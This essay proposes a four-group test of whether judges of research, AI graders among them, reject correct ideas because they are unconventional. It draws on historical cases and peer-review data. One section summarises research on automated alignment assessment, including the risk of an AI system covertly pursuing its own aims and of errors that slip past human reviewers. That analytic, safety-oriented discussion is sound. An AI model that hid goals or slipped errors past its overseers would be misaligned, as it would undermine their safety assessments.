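# Testing whether judges dismiss correct unconventional ideas, using ideas from history that were rejected and later accepted

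## What the test measures and why it is wanted

A judge of ideas, such as a journal referee, a grant panel member or an AI model that grades research proposals, can err by approving a wrong idea (a false acceptance) or by dismissing a correct one (a false rejection). False rejections are hard to count because few people go back to an idea after experts reject it.

One proposed test checks whether a judge dismisses correct ideas because they are unconventional, meaning contrary to what most experts believed at the time. A tester collects ideas that experts once rejected and now accept, removes the names, mixes these ideas with others that looked about as plausible but proved wrong, and counts how often the judge dismisses each kind. Parts of this test exist, but nobody appears to have published a full version.

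False acceptances tend to be discovered when people use the accepted idea. Physicists of the 19th century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The correction was slow, but physicists kept working with the aether and so kept running into problems with it. When a correct idea is rejected, its author loses funding or interest, nobody runs the experiment, and the judge never learns of the mistake. Historians can list only the false rejections where somebody kept pursuing the idea, and we can't know how many others there were.

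### Research that no experiment can check

How much a wrong dismissal matters depends on what else could overturn it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a clear metric improved. Much of the research that makes AI systems more capable is of this kind. In "normal science", his term for fields such as biology and physics, the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was good or a hypothesis fits the data, but new data keep arriving and people can check the mathematics. In "conceptual research", neither experiment nor proof settles much, so people think about the work, argue over it and come to a view, with no further check. His main example is philosophy, and he also includes futurism and some political debate.

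The kinds of research differ in how people can check the work, regardless of the thinking that went into it. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because others could check it by prediction and mathematics. For him, research is conceptual to the extent that no experiment can inform its evaluation before that evaluation is due, so an idea can be conceptual research in one decade and normal science in the next. This makes historical ideas usable for the test, because a judge who sees only the evidence of the time has to decide largely by thinking, while the tester already knows the answer.

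Part of alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is conceptual in this sense. Carlsmith's examples include critiques of approaches that nobody can yet test, accounts of how an AI system might become dangerous, formal definitions of agency, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. AI models have started to do alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a study of whether language models can help align other language models. If AI models come to produce a lot of philosophy or conceptual alignment work, somebody will have to sort it, and the judge's verdict on most of it will be final.

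Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record at evaluating conceptual research, since disagreement in these fields is wide and lasting. He adds that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, even when they disagree about the answers. But these shared standards are of limited help in preventing the rejection of correct ideas, because an unconventional idea can easily violate them.

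### The opposite worry

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute in the UK, worry mainly about false acceptance. Their argument assumes that the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. A programme of automated alignment research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not covertly pursuing its own aims. Reaching that estimate involves tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is using indirect measurements, such as honesty tests, to predict how a system will behave when the stakes are real. Another is combining evidence whose errors are correlated. For example, ten papers that rest on the same assumption can look like ten independent reasons for confidence.

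Some errors will get through whether humans or AIs do the research. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to be harder to spot than human researchers' errors, partly because training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers miss, and partly because the mistakes may not look like human ones. Later experiments would expose many of these errors in physics, but in alignment an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anybody notices the mistake.

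The obvious response is to make judges stricter, but a judge who raises the bar for everything also dismisses more of the right ideas. There is a fair argument for leaning towards rejection anyway, because dismissing a good alignment idea loses time, whereas a bad safety assessment could do irreversible harm. But objections are ideas too, and dismissing a correct one can lead a judge to accept a bad assessment. Suppose a critic points out, on unfamiliar grounds, that the ten papers share a false assumption. If the judge dismisses the critic, the assessment stands.

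A scientist rejected by one journal could try another with different referees. But if many institutions screen ideas with copies of one model, a second opinion will probably repeat the first. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about AI systems that produce research, whose errors are correlated because they share weights and training data, and it also applies to AI systems that judge research. They also note that whole scientific fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas, so their account of flawed judgement includes rejecting good ideas, although their warning is about accepting bad ones.

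### The test in outline

The judge sees one item at a time. An item consists of a claim, the argument for it and the evidence available at a stated date, the item date. Here is an invented one:

> *Item date: 1911.* In one river valley, apple trees drop their leaves in midsummer and die within three years. Most botanists blame late frosts. One investigator argues that an insect, too small for growers to have noticed, carries a disease from tree to tree. Deaths spread outwards from single trees. Eleven trees under fine netting stayed healthy, while nine of their fourteen uncovered neighbours died. The investigator has not found the insect, and some orchards on the valley floor, where frost is worst, lost all their trees in one season.

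Suppose that in this invented world somebody found the insect in 1930 and botanists now accept the theory. The theory is then a vindicated idea, meaning one that experts at first rejected or resisted and that the relevant field accepts today. A judge who dismisses it commits a false rejection.

Counting the dismissals across forty items like this one would be useless on its own, because a judge could score forty out of forty by approving everything or by working out what kind of test it was taking. The test therefore also needs matched wrong ideas, which looked as plausible and as unconventional as the vindicated ones but turned out to be mistaken. A judge that approves everything would get all of these wrong.

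A judge that dismisses half of the unconventional ideas that were later accepted may be reacting to their unconventionality, or it may dismiss half of all correct ideas, including conventional ones. Telling these explanations apart requires a set of correct, conventional ideas. The last set the test needs is incorrect ideas that were conventional in their day, which show whether the judge accepts whatever sounds conventional.

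| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconventional at the item date** | Vindicated idea, such as the insect theory | Matched wrong idea, such as an equally well-argued theory of poisoned river water |
| **Conventional at the item date** | Majority view that has held up | Majority view that later fell, such as the aether |

Resistance to correct novelty is a comparison within the column of right ideas. It means rejecting correct ideas more often when they are unconventional than when they are conventional, with the quality of argument held equal. As a number:

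resistance = (share of right unconventional ideas rejected) − (share of right conventional ideas rejected)

Invented figures for four judges show how this differs from other faults. Each cell gives the percentage of ideas that the judge rejects.

| Judge | Right, conventional | Right, unconventional | Wrong, conventional | Wrong, unconventional | Resistance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
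| Strict with everything | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Cannot tell right from wrong | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Resistant | 10 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 40 |

The strict judge dismisses four in ten vindicated ideas, but it is just as harsh on orthodox ones. A tester who had only vindicated ideas would wrongly call it closed-minded. Psychologists call a judge's strictness its criterion, and its ability to separate right ideas from wrong ones its sensitivity. The strict judge has a high criterion and decent sensitivity, while the judge that rejects half of everything has no sensitivity.

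The rejection rates for wrong ideas also help to explain why a judge is resistant. The judge in the table rejects 90 percent of wrong unconventional ideas and 60 percent of wrong conventional ones, so it seems to hold unconventional ideas to a higher standard. If it had rejected only 50 percent of the wrong unconventional ideas, the same 40 points of resistance would have come from an inability to tell good unconventional ideas from bad ones. Lowering the standard might help the judge in the table, but it would not help a judge with that inability.

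Resistance to unconventional ideas may not be a fault, since most such ideas outside a test are probably wrong and a sensible judge might well hold them to a higher standard. This objection is reasonable, but its strength depends on what the tester asked the judge to decide.

### Correct, probable, or worth pursuing

A careful judge in 1911 might have answered no when asked whether the insect theory was correct, 15 percent when asked how probable it was, and yes when asked whether it was worth pursuing, since netting is cheap. These answers do not conflict, because an idea is worth pursuing when its probability times the value of being right exceeds the cost of finding out. If a larger netting trial costs 1 unit and a correct theory would save orchards worth 50, a 15 percent chance is worth 7.5 units, well above the cost.

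Resistance can therefore show up under one question and not under the others. A judge that lowers an idea's probability from 15 percent to 2 percent because the idea is unconventional would answer "no" at either probability when asked whether the idea is correct, so only the probabilities reveal the resistance. Another judge may assign fair probabilities but refuse to recommend any work on an odd idea, perhaps because backing one that fails looks foolish. A judge may also say "no" to an idea that was later vindicated, which counts as a false rejection, yet recommend the experiment that would have shown it was correct.

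When nobody can check an idea quickly, the most important question is probably whether it is worth pursuing, because the answer decides whether the idea gets a second look. Bowkis and colleagues list this judgment among the important tasks that are hard to supervise. It is also the judgment that history is least useful for grading. We can say whether the insect theory was correct, but whether it deserved a trial in 1911 depends on the costs and on what else the money could have funded. Plenty of wrong ideas deserved a trial, so a judge who recommends work on a matched wrong idea has not necessarily made a mistake.

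### What exists and what is still a proposal

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to use all four groups and score answers by whether the idea was true. Several use expert opinion instead. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 machine-learning proposals from submissions to the ICLR conference and labels them with reviewers' soundness scores. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks AI models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60 percent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 percent for human experts. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks for the sort of argument found in philosophy and AI futurism. One of them, LMCA, uses expert ratings because no ground truth is accessible.

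An answer key based on expert judgments cannot reveal the experts' own false rejections. If the reviewers turned down a sound idea, a model that agrees with them gains a point. The way TASTE was built probably makes this problem worse. Before discussing their scores, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, close to chance, so Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This was a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it is likely to exclude proposals that leave experts unsure.

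Other benchmarks rely on later evidence. *Proof of Time* (2026) checks models' forecasts about research against later signals such as citations, and *HindSight* (2026) scores ideas by whether later published work matches them. The second method may undervalue revolutionary ideas, as *HindSight* acknowledges, because an idea that opens a new direction has little published work to match. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tests whether models can recognise that an idea is new, not whether they can recognise that it is right.

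It is unclear whether AI judges would resist unconventional ideas or favour them. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, describe an aversion to novelty among people who screen product ideas, and warn that AI trained on past screening decisions will reproduce the panel's biases on a larger scale. But *BiasScope* (2026) lists a "novelty bias", a tendency of language models to favour unconventional ideas over established solutions that may work better, and *HindSight* reports that AI judges reward ambitious framing over real foresight. A judge with those habits could reject correct ideas more often when they are conventional, which would give it a negative resistance score.

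Carlsmith has proposed a related test for the opposite error, accepting bad arguments. The tester writes subtly bad philosophical arguments, finds people who miss the flaws, and sees whether AI assistance helps them. A judge that rejects everything would pass this test unless it also included sound arguments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research as a source of hard judgements with known answers, provided the results came after the AI model's training data ended. Famous historical cases don't meet that condition, so the judge may remember how the idea fared, a problem called contamination.

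An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports the closest experiment to a trial run of this test. It gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model five episodes, three historical and two constructed. One historical episode was the dispute over quasicrystals, crystals with a pattern that never repeats, which Linus Pauling argued were ordinary crystals grown together. For each episode, the model had to choose which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the existing description. It chose correctly in 87 percent of 60 trials when it saw the real names and in 48 percent when the experimenters had renamed every identifier, with 50 percent expected from guessing. The model seems to have relied more on memory than on judgment in these episodes. The experiment does not measure resistance, positive or negative, because the model could not reject both accounts and there was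 no conventional group for comparison. The four-group test that would measure it is still a proposal.

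## Finding ideas that were rejected and later accepted

The test requires ideas that were rejected and later accepted, and the record of these is incomplete. An idea can be found only if someone wrote down the rejection and someone later took the idea up again. The obvious sources are the recollections of successful scientists, the submission files of journals and conferences, and citation databases that show which old papers became popular late. Each source over-represents a different kind of idea.

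### Laureates' own accounts

For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009), Campanario searched autobiographies, Nobel lectures, interviews and other personal accounts by laureates in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine. He found 19 future laureates who met resistance from their field and 24 who met it from journal editors or referees. He counted only cases supported by the laureate's own testimony, so he left out Hartmut Michel, a 1988 chemistry laureate, even though *Nature* had admitted in print that it rejected one of Michel's key papers.

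These accounts rely on the winners' memories, often decades later, and the referees seldom get to reply. Surviving letters can show that a paper was rejected for a different reason than people assume. In 1937 *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's first report on the citric acid cycle, a series of reactions by which cells extract energy from food. In a letter that Campanario reproduces, the editor explained that the journal already had enough letters to fill seven or eight weeks, and said he could keep the report until the backlog cleared. Krebs sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. A tester who knew only that *Nature* had declined the report would probably assume that someone there had doubted the idea.

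Campanario's collection also has no comparison group. More than 500 people had won a science Nobel by 2008, so his 43 laureates are fewer than a tenth of them, but this fraction doesn't show how often laureates met resistance. Laureates who had an easy time had little reason to write about it, and others may have had a hard time and kept quiet. We also don't know how ordinary papers fared at the same journals. A journal that rejects most of what it receives will reject some work that later wins a Nobel, even if its referees have nothing against new ideas. Campanario says that his sample is not systematic and that his results do not generalise to all laureates.

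A laureate's rejected idea may not have proved right, either. The physicist Sheldon Glashow, one of the 19, recalled that people thought he and his colleagues were mad in 1974 for proposing a single theory of all the forces between elementary particles. He won his prize for earlier work that unified two of those forces. The 1974 theory predicted that protons decay, but nobody has seen this happen, and experiments have ruled out the theory's simplest version. A tester who copied Campanario's list without checking it would count an unconfirmed idea as vindicated.

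### The stated ground of rejection

Some of the 24 laureates shared a paper, so their accounts cover 21 episodes. Campanario does not sort the episodes by reason for rejection, but his descriptions allow a rough count.

| Stated ground | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Referees doubted the claim | 5 | Superfluid helium-3, self-splicing RNA, the hepatitis virus |
| Too little evidence | 1 | Macfarlane Burnet's work on antibodies |
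| Not interesting, original or important enough | 5 | The scanning tunnelling microscope, the polymerase chain reaction |
| Outside the journal's subject | 1 | Arne Tiselius's method for separating proteins |
| No room in the journal | 1 | The citric acid cycle |
| Conclusions likely to cause disputes | 1 | Richard Willstätter's work on chlorophyll |
| No clear ground reported | 7 | Magnetic resonance imaging, the heterostructure laser |

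Only the first row tests resistance to a correct claim. In 1972 David Lee, Douglas Osheroff and Robert Richardson submitted evidence to *Physical Review Letters* that helium-3 behaves strangely within three thousandths of a degree of absolute zero. A referee argued that the system "cannot do what the authors are suggesting it does". This case suits the test well because the three physicists made a definite claim about the world, the referee gave a reason for thinking it false, and physicists now accept the claim.

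Tiselius's case is of little use for this test, though it looks similar in a list of rejected Nobel papers. A biochemistry journal turned his paper down because it was too "physical". When a physical chemistry journal published it, the response was immediate and very positive, and he received a great many letters from readers. Nothing suggests that anybody thought the method would fail, so an AI judge that approved of the idea would show no more openness than the editors who rejected it.

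A referee's stated reason for rejecting an idea may also differ from the real one. A referee called Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer's first paper on the scanning tunnelling microscope "not interesting enough", but people had often told them that the instrument should not work even in principle. The referee may have been politely expressing disbelief. Without evidence of that, the case is better for testing whether a judge thinks an idea is worth pursuing than whether the judge thinks it is correct. The tester should ask the judge the same question that the original referee answered.

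It also matters which version of an idea people rejected. When a journal told Burnet that his antibody paper needed more experimental support, he collected more data. Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, an unusual behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields, contained mistakes that a referee caught, and Campanario accepts that the rejection was justified. A test item based on the improved version would make the original referee's judgment look much worse than it was.

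Some of the best candidates come from the 19 laureates who met resistance outside the journals. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health for money to test whether researchers could target a chosen gene in mammalian cells. The reviewers turned him down because they thought the new DNA had only a vanishingly small chance of finding its matching sequence. Four years later he applied to the same panel with evidence that it worked, and the panel's critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The record therefore includes the panel's original reason, its date and its later reversal. Howard Temin's proposal that some RNA viruses copy themselves by way of DNA also met open hostility, because it seemed to contradict a central principle of molecular biology.

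But the same group of 19 includes discoveries that hardly anybody considered. Allan Cormack's papers of 1963 and 1964, which helped lead to the CT scanner, had been cited only seven times by 1973. Alexander Fleming recalled that few people paid attention to penicillin before the late 1930s. Neglect can do as much damage as rejection, but a test of judgement needs cases where somebody considered the idea and dismissed it.

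### Whole pools of submissions

A tester can avoid relying only on ideas that later succeeded by starting with all the manuscripts submitted to a journal. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the 946 they rejected, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014). Manuscripts that reviewers liked tended to receive more citations, but the three journals had between them rejected the 14 papers that became the most cited.

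This is less damning than it sounds, because the editors rejected so many manuscripts. If they had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published, there would have been about a one in three chance that the 14 most cited were all among the other 757. The real result is somewhat more striking than that, because publication in a journal such as *The Lancet* itself attracts citations, which should have favoured the 62. Fiona Godlee, then editor-in-chief of the *BMJ*, one of the three journals, pointed out that an editor might reject an excellent biotechnology study simply because the journal is for clinicians. Judged by citations alone, that decision would look like a mistake.

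In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts later received about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Editors seem to have predicted citations fairly well on average, though they could still have badly misjudged a few papers.

Machine-learning conferences have also rejected papers that later became highly cited. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence traced the 1,264 papers that the NeurIPS conference rejected in 2014. Reviewers' quality scores for these papers correlated only weakly with later citations, and the most cited rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) also found many highly cited papers among those that another conference,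 ICLR, rejected between 2017 and 2019. But papers that ICLR reviewers scored higher did tend to be cited more. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports a rank correlation between scores and citations of 0.58 for 2017 and 0.47 for 2020, where 1 would mean that both ranked the papers identically.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied a much larger pool, the 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and asked whether review scores pick out papers that redirect later research. To measure redirection, Huang had an algorithm wander at random along the citation links between ICLR papers. From these walks it learned two lists of numbers, or vectors, for each paper. The past vector **p** reflects the work that the paper builds on, and the future vector **f** reflects the work that builds on the paper. The redirection score is

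Δ = 1 − (**f** · **p**) / (|**f**| |**p**|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If later work resembles earlier work, the vectors point in nearly the same direction and Δ is close to 0. Δ grows as later work moves away from earlier work.

Δ had almost no correlation with the average, variance or range of a paper's review scores (all correlations were within 0.005 of zero). The average Δ was 0.760 for accepted papers and 0.762 for rejected ones. Slightly more of the rejected papers were in the top tenth by Δ, 10.3 percent compared with 9.5 percent of accepted papers.

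Redirecting research is different from being correct, because a false idea can send a field in a new direction for years and a sound result may only confirm what people were already doing. Huang's results therefore do not show that ICLR reviewers cannot recognise a correct idea. Huang suggests that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit, which have little to do with changing a field's direction, and does not conclude that peer review has failed.

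The measurement also has problems. Huang labels the correlations as covering 8,586 accepted papers, and leaving out papers with low scores would tend to weaken any correlation. When Huang generated the random walks differently, the new ranking of papers correlated slightly negatively with the original (between −0.18 and −0.10). A measure this unstable for individual papers would probably correlate poorly with review scores even if reviewers were good at spotting redirection. Huang argues that comparisons between large groups of papers are more reliable, which seems fair, since Δ did well at identifying the most cited papers.

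Huang also reports that 71.2 percent of the 24,900 rejected papers never reappeared on the preprint server arXiv or in any other indexed venue. If so, most rejected ideas in this pool left no later record for a tester to follow. But the counts are not clearly consistent. Only 7,167 rejected papers reappeared, yet Huang calculated Δ for 13,716 rejected papers. Huang also matched 27,843 submissions to records in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers. Since ICLR accepted only 11,213, at least 16,630 of the matched papers were rejected. Perhaps the database includes some submissions that appeared only on the conference's own site. Huang does not explain the difference, and the share of papers that never reappeared could be well below 71.2 percent.

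Huang also tested an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Huang gave it each paper's title and abstract and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how far the paper would make researchers abandon earlier directions. Huang then checked whether high ratings went to the 739 papers that other ICLR papers cited most. Huang measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top paper gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen other paper. The model's AUC was 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

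We can infer little from that figure about resistance to correct ideas. Huang's prompt included the instruction that a widely cited paper may merely consolidate existing work and that a lightly cited one may be disruptive, so there was no reason to expect the model's ratings to predict citations. When Huang instead compared the ratings with labels that a Claude model had given to 50 papers, the AUC was 0.75. The two models partly agreed on which abstracts looked disruptive, but only nine of the 50 papers were labeled "disruptive", and no human expert checked whether the models' judgments were sound.

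Another drawback of machine-learning papers as test items is that many offer a tool instead of a disputed claim. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track devoted to refutations, lists several important methods that reviewers initially rejected. NeurIPS rejected knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, in 2014. ICLR rejected Adam, now a standard method for training neural networks, before reversing its decision. *ReviewGuard* (2026) lists more recent examples, including MMBench, a set of test questions for AI models that gathered 1,618 citations after its rejection, but cautions that such examples do not establish that the reviews were mistaken. A set of test questions may be useful, but it is not a claim that can be true or false. To use a method as a test item, the tester would have to find a specific prediction that reviewers doubted, such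 as that networks would learn faster with Adam than with existing methods.

### Papers recognised late

Citation databases go back much further than conference files. Researchers who study them use the name "sleeping beauty" for a paper that attracts little notice for years and then becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22.4 million papers for them. Earlier searches had relied on arbitrary cut-offs, such as a minimum number of years asleep. Ke and colleagues replaced these with a single score, the beauty coefficient:

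B = Σ (ℓ<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>) / max(1, c<sub>t</sub>), summed from t = 0 to t<sub>m</sub>

Here c<sub>t</sub> is the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, t<sub>m</sub> is the year in which it receives the most, and ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the height in year t of a straight line from its citations in year 0 to its peak. B adds up how far the paper's citations fell below this line, giving more weight to years with few citations. If a paper got no citations for ten years (t = 0 to 9) and then 20 in year 10, the line would rise by 2 a year, so B = 0 + 2 + 4 + ... + 18 = 90. That score would place the paper in the top 1 percent of the database. A paper that climbed steadily from 0 to 20 would score 0.

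Ke and colleagues found that papers fall along a continuous range of delay in recognition, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* attributes to Glänzel and Garfield an older estimate that 1.3 papers in 10,000 are neglected at first and highly cited later. Even at that rate, a database of this size would contain about 2,900 such papers.

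Few of these papers seem to present ideas that were rejected. The 15 with the highest scores are mostly techniques and measurements, such as a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide that became popular in 2007 and Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis. For about 80 percent of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Often a new field had found a use for an old result that the original field had never disputed. *Delayed Recognition* lists eight causes that researchers have proposed for late recognition, and several of them, including information overload, weak promotion and an author's modest communication skills, don't involve disbelief.

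The clearest exception among the top 15 is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Citations to it rose sharply in the 1990s, but most physicists today reject its conclusion and cite it because it drew attention to entanglement. A tester who assumed that late popularity proves an idea right would mark a judge wrong for agreeing with most physicists today. Citation records can help find candidates, but testers still need evidence that somebody rejected each idea and that the idea was right.

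### Ideas that nobody revived

Correct ideas that nobody revived are missing from any collection of vindicated ones. Ke and colleagues left out about 12.8 million papers with no citations. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*, found that a medical paper's chance of a late revival falls rapidly the longer it goes with few or no citations. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a ten-year-old paper without citations never to be cited.

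The ideas that survived rejection probably differ from those that were lost. Their authors may have been stubborn or had secure jobs, or the ideas may have been cheap to test by experiment. If the survivors also tended to have better evidence at the start, a judge will find them easier to accept than the average lost idea, and the test will understate how often the judge rejects correct ideas. The test could instead overstate this if historians mainly remember the survivors that sounded most absurd.

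Choosing ideas because experts rejected them also biases any comparison between an AI judge and those experts. The experts are wrong about every idea in the set by construction, and some of their rejections were bad luck. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same 166 submissions and, as Huang notes, reached different decisions on 25.9 percent of them. A second referee in 1972 might have welcomed the helium-3 paper. An AI model that accepts half of the set has therefore not necessarily shown better judgement than the experts. It would help to include some equally unconventional correct ideas that editors accepted at the first attempt, and to report the results for these separately.

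*Shoulda-Listened Futures*, by the economist Robin Hanson, suggests a way to find the lost ideas. Authors who feel underrated would pay about $10 per work into a fund. At a real return of 3 percent, each dollar would become about $19 after a century. Historians would then assess a random 1 percent of the works, with nearly $20,000 available for each assessment. They would divide a fixed total of attention among the works according to how much each could have sped up the discovery of valuable truths, so they could not flatter everybody. Meanwhile, people could bet on the eventual verdicts. Hanson also proposes a trial that could start now, in which several independent groups of historians assess papers from one or two centuries ago and compare their answers.

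A reader of Hanson's post objected that posterity has its own biases, because the winners of past disputes keep their prestige. A loyalist who argued against American independence might get a less fair hearing today than in the 1770s. This is a serious problem for political ideas, but it matters less for claims that a historian can check against experiments, such as the one about helium-3. Even then, historians may be reluctant to spend time on authors they have never heard of.

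The useful part for the test is the random draw. A tester could apply it as follows:

1. Choose a closed pool of submissions or grant proposals whose reviews survive, old enough for later evidence to have settled most of the claims.
2. Keep the rejected ones that make a definite claim which a reviewer or editor doubted in writing. Count the rejections for scope, space or lack of interest, and set them aside.
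3. Take every claim that later became well known, and a random share of the rest.
4. Have specialists work out which claims were right, and report how many they could not settle.
5. Weight each idea by the number of claims it stands for.

Suppose a pool contains 2,000 doubted claims, of which 40 later became well known. The tester takes all 40 and one in twenty of the other 1,960, which is 98. Specialists judge 12 of the 40 and 3 of the 98 to be correct. Each of those 3 represents 20 claims, so the pool contains an estimated 12 + 60 = 72 correct claims, only a sixth of them well known. If a judge dismisses 6 of the 12 and 2 of the 3, the unweighted rate of false rejection is 8 / 15, or 53 percent. The weighted rate is (6 + 40) / 72, or 64 percent.

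This example depends mostly on three obscure ideas, so a real test would need to draw many more. That would take a lot of specialist work, since the specialists here had to examine 138 claims to find 15 correct ones, although some of the others could serve as matched wrong ideas. Campanario suggests searching the archives of journals that rejected future laureates, but warns that the confidentiality of refereeing could make the letters hard to obtain. ICLR's reviews are open, but Huang's pool starts only in 2017, so there has been little time for later evidence to show which claims were correct. Until older archives open, most items will probably have to come from well-known cases such as helium-3 and gene targeting, and their results should be kept separate from those of any randomly drawn ideas.

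## Deciding whether an idea was right and whether rejecting it was a mistake

Each item in the test needs one label for whether the claim is true by present knowledge and another for how strongly the evidence at the item date supported it. Suppose the investigator of the dying apple trees had guessed that an insect was to blame without putting up any netting. The guess would still be true, but a botanist who dismissed it in 1911 would have reasoned well.

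Historians can often agree on the first label and still argue about the second. Continental drift is the best-documented example.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and similar fossils, rock formations and mountain belts appear on continents that oceans now separate. Some rocks in temperate regions hold traces of tropical or icy climates. Geologists already knew about the fossils and usually explained them by land that had sunk beneath the sea. In a passage from 1912 that Scientific American reproduces, Wegener replied that a continent is lighter than the material it rests on, so it could not have sunk.

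Most geologists rejected continental drift, especially in the United States, and some of their objections were sound. Wegener suggested that tides and forces from the Earth's rotation moved the continents. In 1924 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys attacked this explanation, and simple calculations showed that the forces were far too weak. Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* holds that geologists were wrong to reject drift, but accepts that Jeffreys won this argument easily. Wegener himself conceded in 1929 that nobody had yet found an adequate force, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*. The geologist Philip Lake also fairly complained that Wegener had distorted the shapes of the continents to make them fit together, as Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) recounts.

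Jeffreys also raised a weaker objection, arguing from earthquake waves that the rock beneath the continents was too stiff to let them move. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheets melted, which suggests that the rock below yields to slow, steady pressure. The British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that the same rock could be rigid during an earthquake and still flow over long periods. In 1929 he proposed that heat from radioactivity kept the rock circulating and that these currents carried the continents along.

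Because of this debate, the historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *Continental Drift* that the lack of a mechanism was not why geologists rejected drift. She attributes the American rejection to earlier commitments, including a preference for modest theories built from observation and a particular model of how the crust floats. Many geologists also accepted the explanation of the fossils that Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed in 1933, in which narrow land bridges had risen and later sunk, although the fossils were the only evidence for these bridges.

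Oreskes makes a good case about what influenced American geologists, but this does not settle what they should have concluded from the evidence. Holmes had described a possible cause of drift but had not shown that the currents existed. A careful judge in 1930 could have rejected the forces Wegener proposed and seriously doubted drift, but had no good grounds for calling drift impossible.

The decisive evidence came later. In the 1950s British geophysicists found from the magnetism of old rocks that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved, and comparisons with India and Australia pointed to the continents. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Lawrence Morley, and independently Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, realised that a spreading sea floor should carry parallel stripes of rock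 magnetised in opposite directions, because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. By 1966 survey data had confirmed the stripes. Within two years geophysicists had developed plate tectonics, the theory that continents ride on large moving plates.

A test item dated 1930 has to leave all of this out, and the historians who label the item have to ignore it too. The Yale geologist Chester Longwell, who had opposed continental drift since the 1920s, said in 1968 that its supporters may have been right but had based most of their case "on the wrong reasons". Mountain Mystery calls this sour grapes. People can be right for bad reasons, but the remark is mostly unfair to Wegener. Plate tectonics has largely confirmed his evidence from fossils, rocks and climate, so the criticism is fair only about the forces he proposed.

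### Heliocentrism before the telescope

Continental drift had a lot of evidence in 1930. The claim that the Earth goes round the Sun had much less in 1600, although it is just as true. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax. Astronomers looked for it and found nothing. Followers of Copernicus answered that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe objected that the stars seemed to have a measurable width, so at such distances they would have to be absurdly large. This width was an illusion, but nobody knew that then. Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement of parallax in 1838.

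Brahe also had an alternative to heliocentrism, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. It fitted the observations about as well and predicted no stellar parallax. Galileo's discovery in 1610 that Venus has phases like the Moon ruled out Ptolemy's system but was consistent with Brahe's. A judge who gave heliocentrism a one-in-five chance of being right in 1600 would probably have been more reasonable than one who was sure of it.

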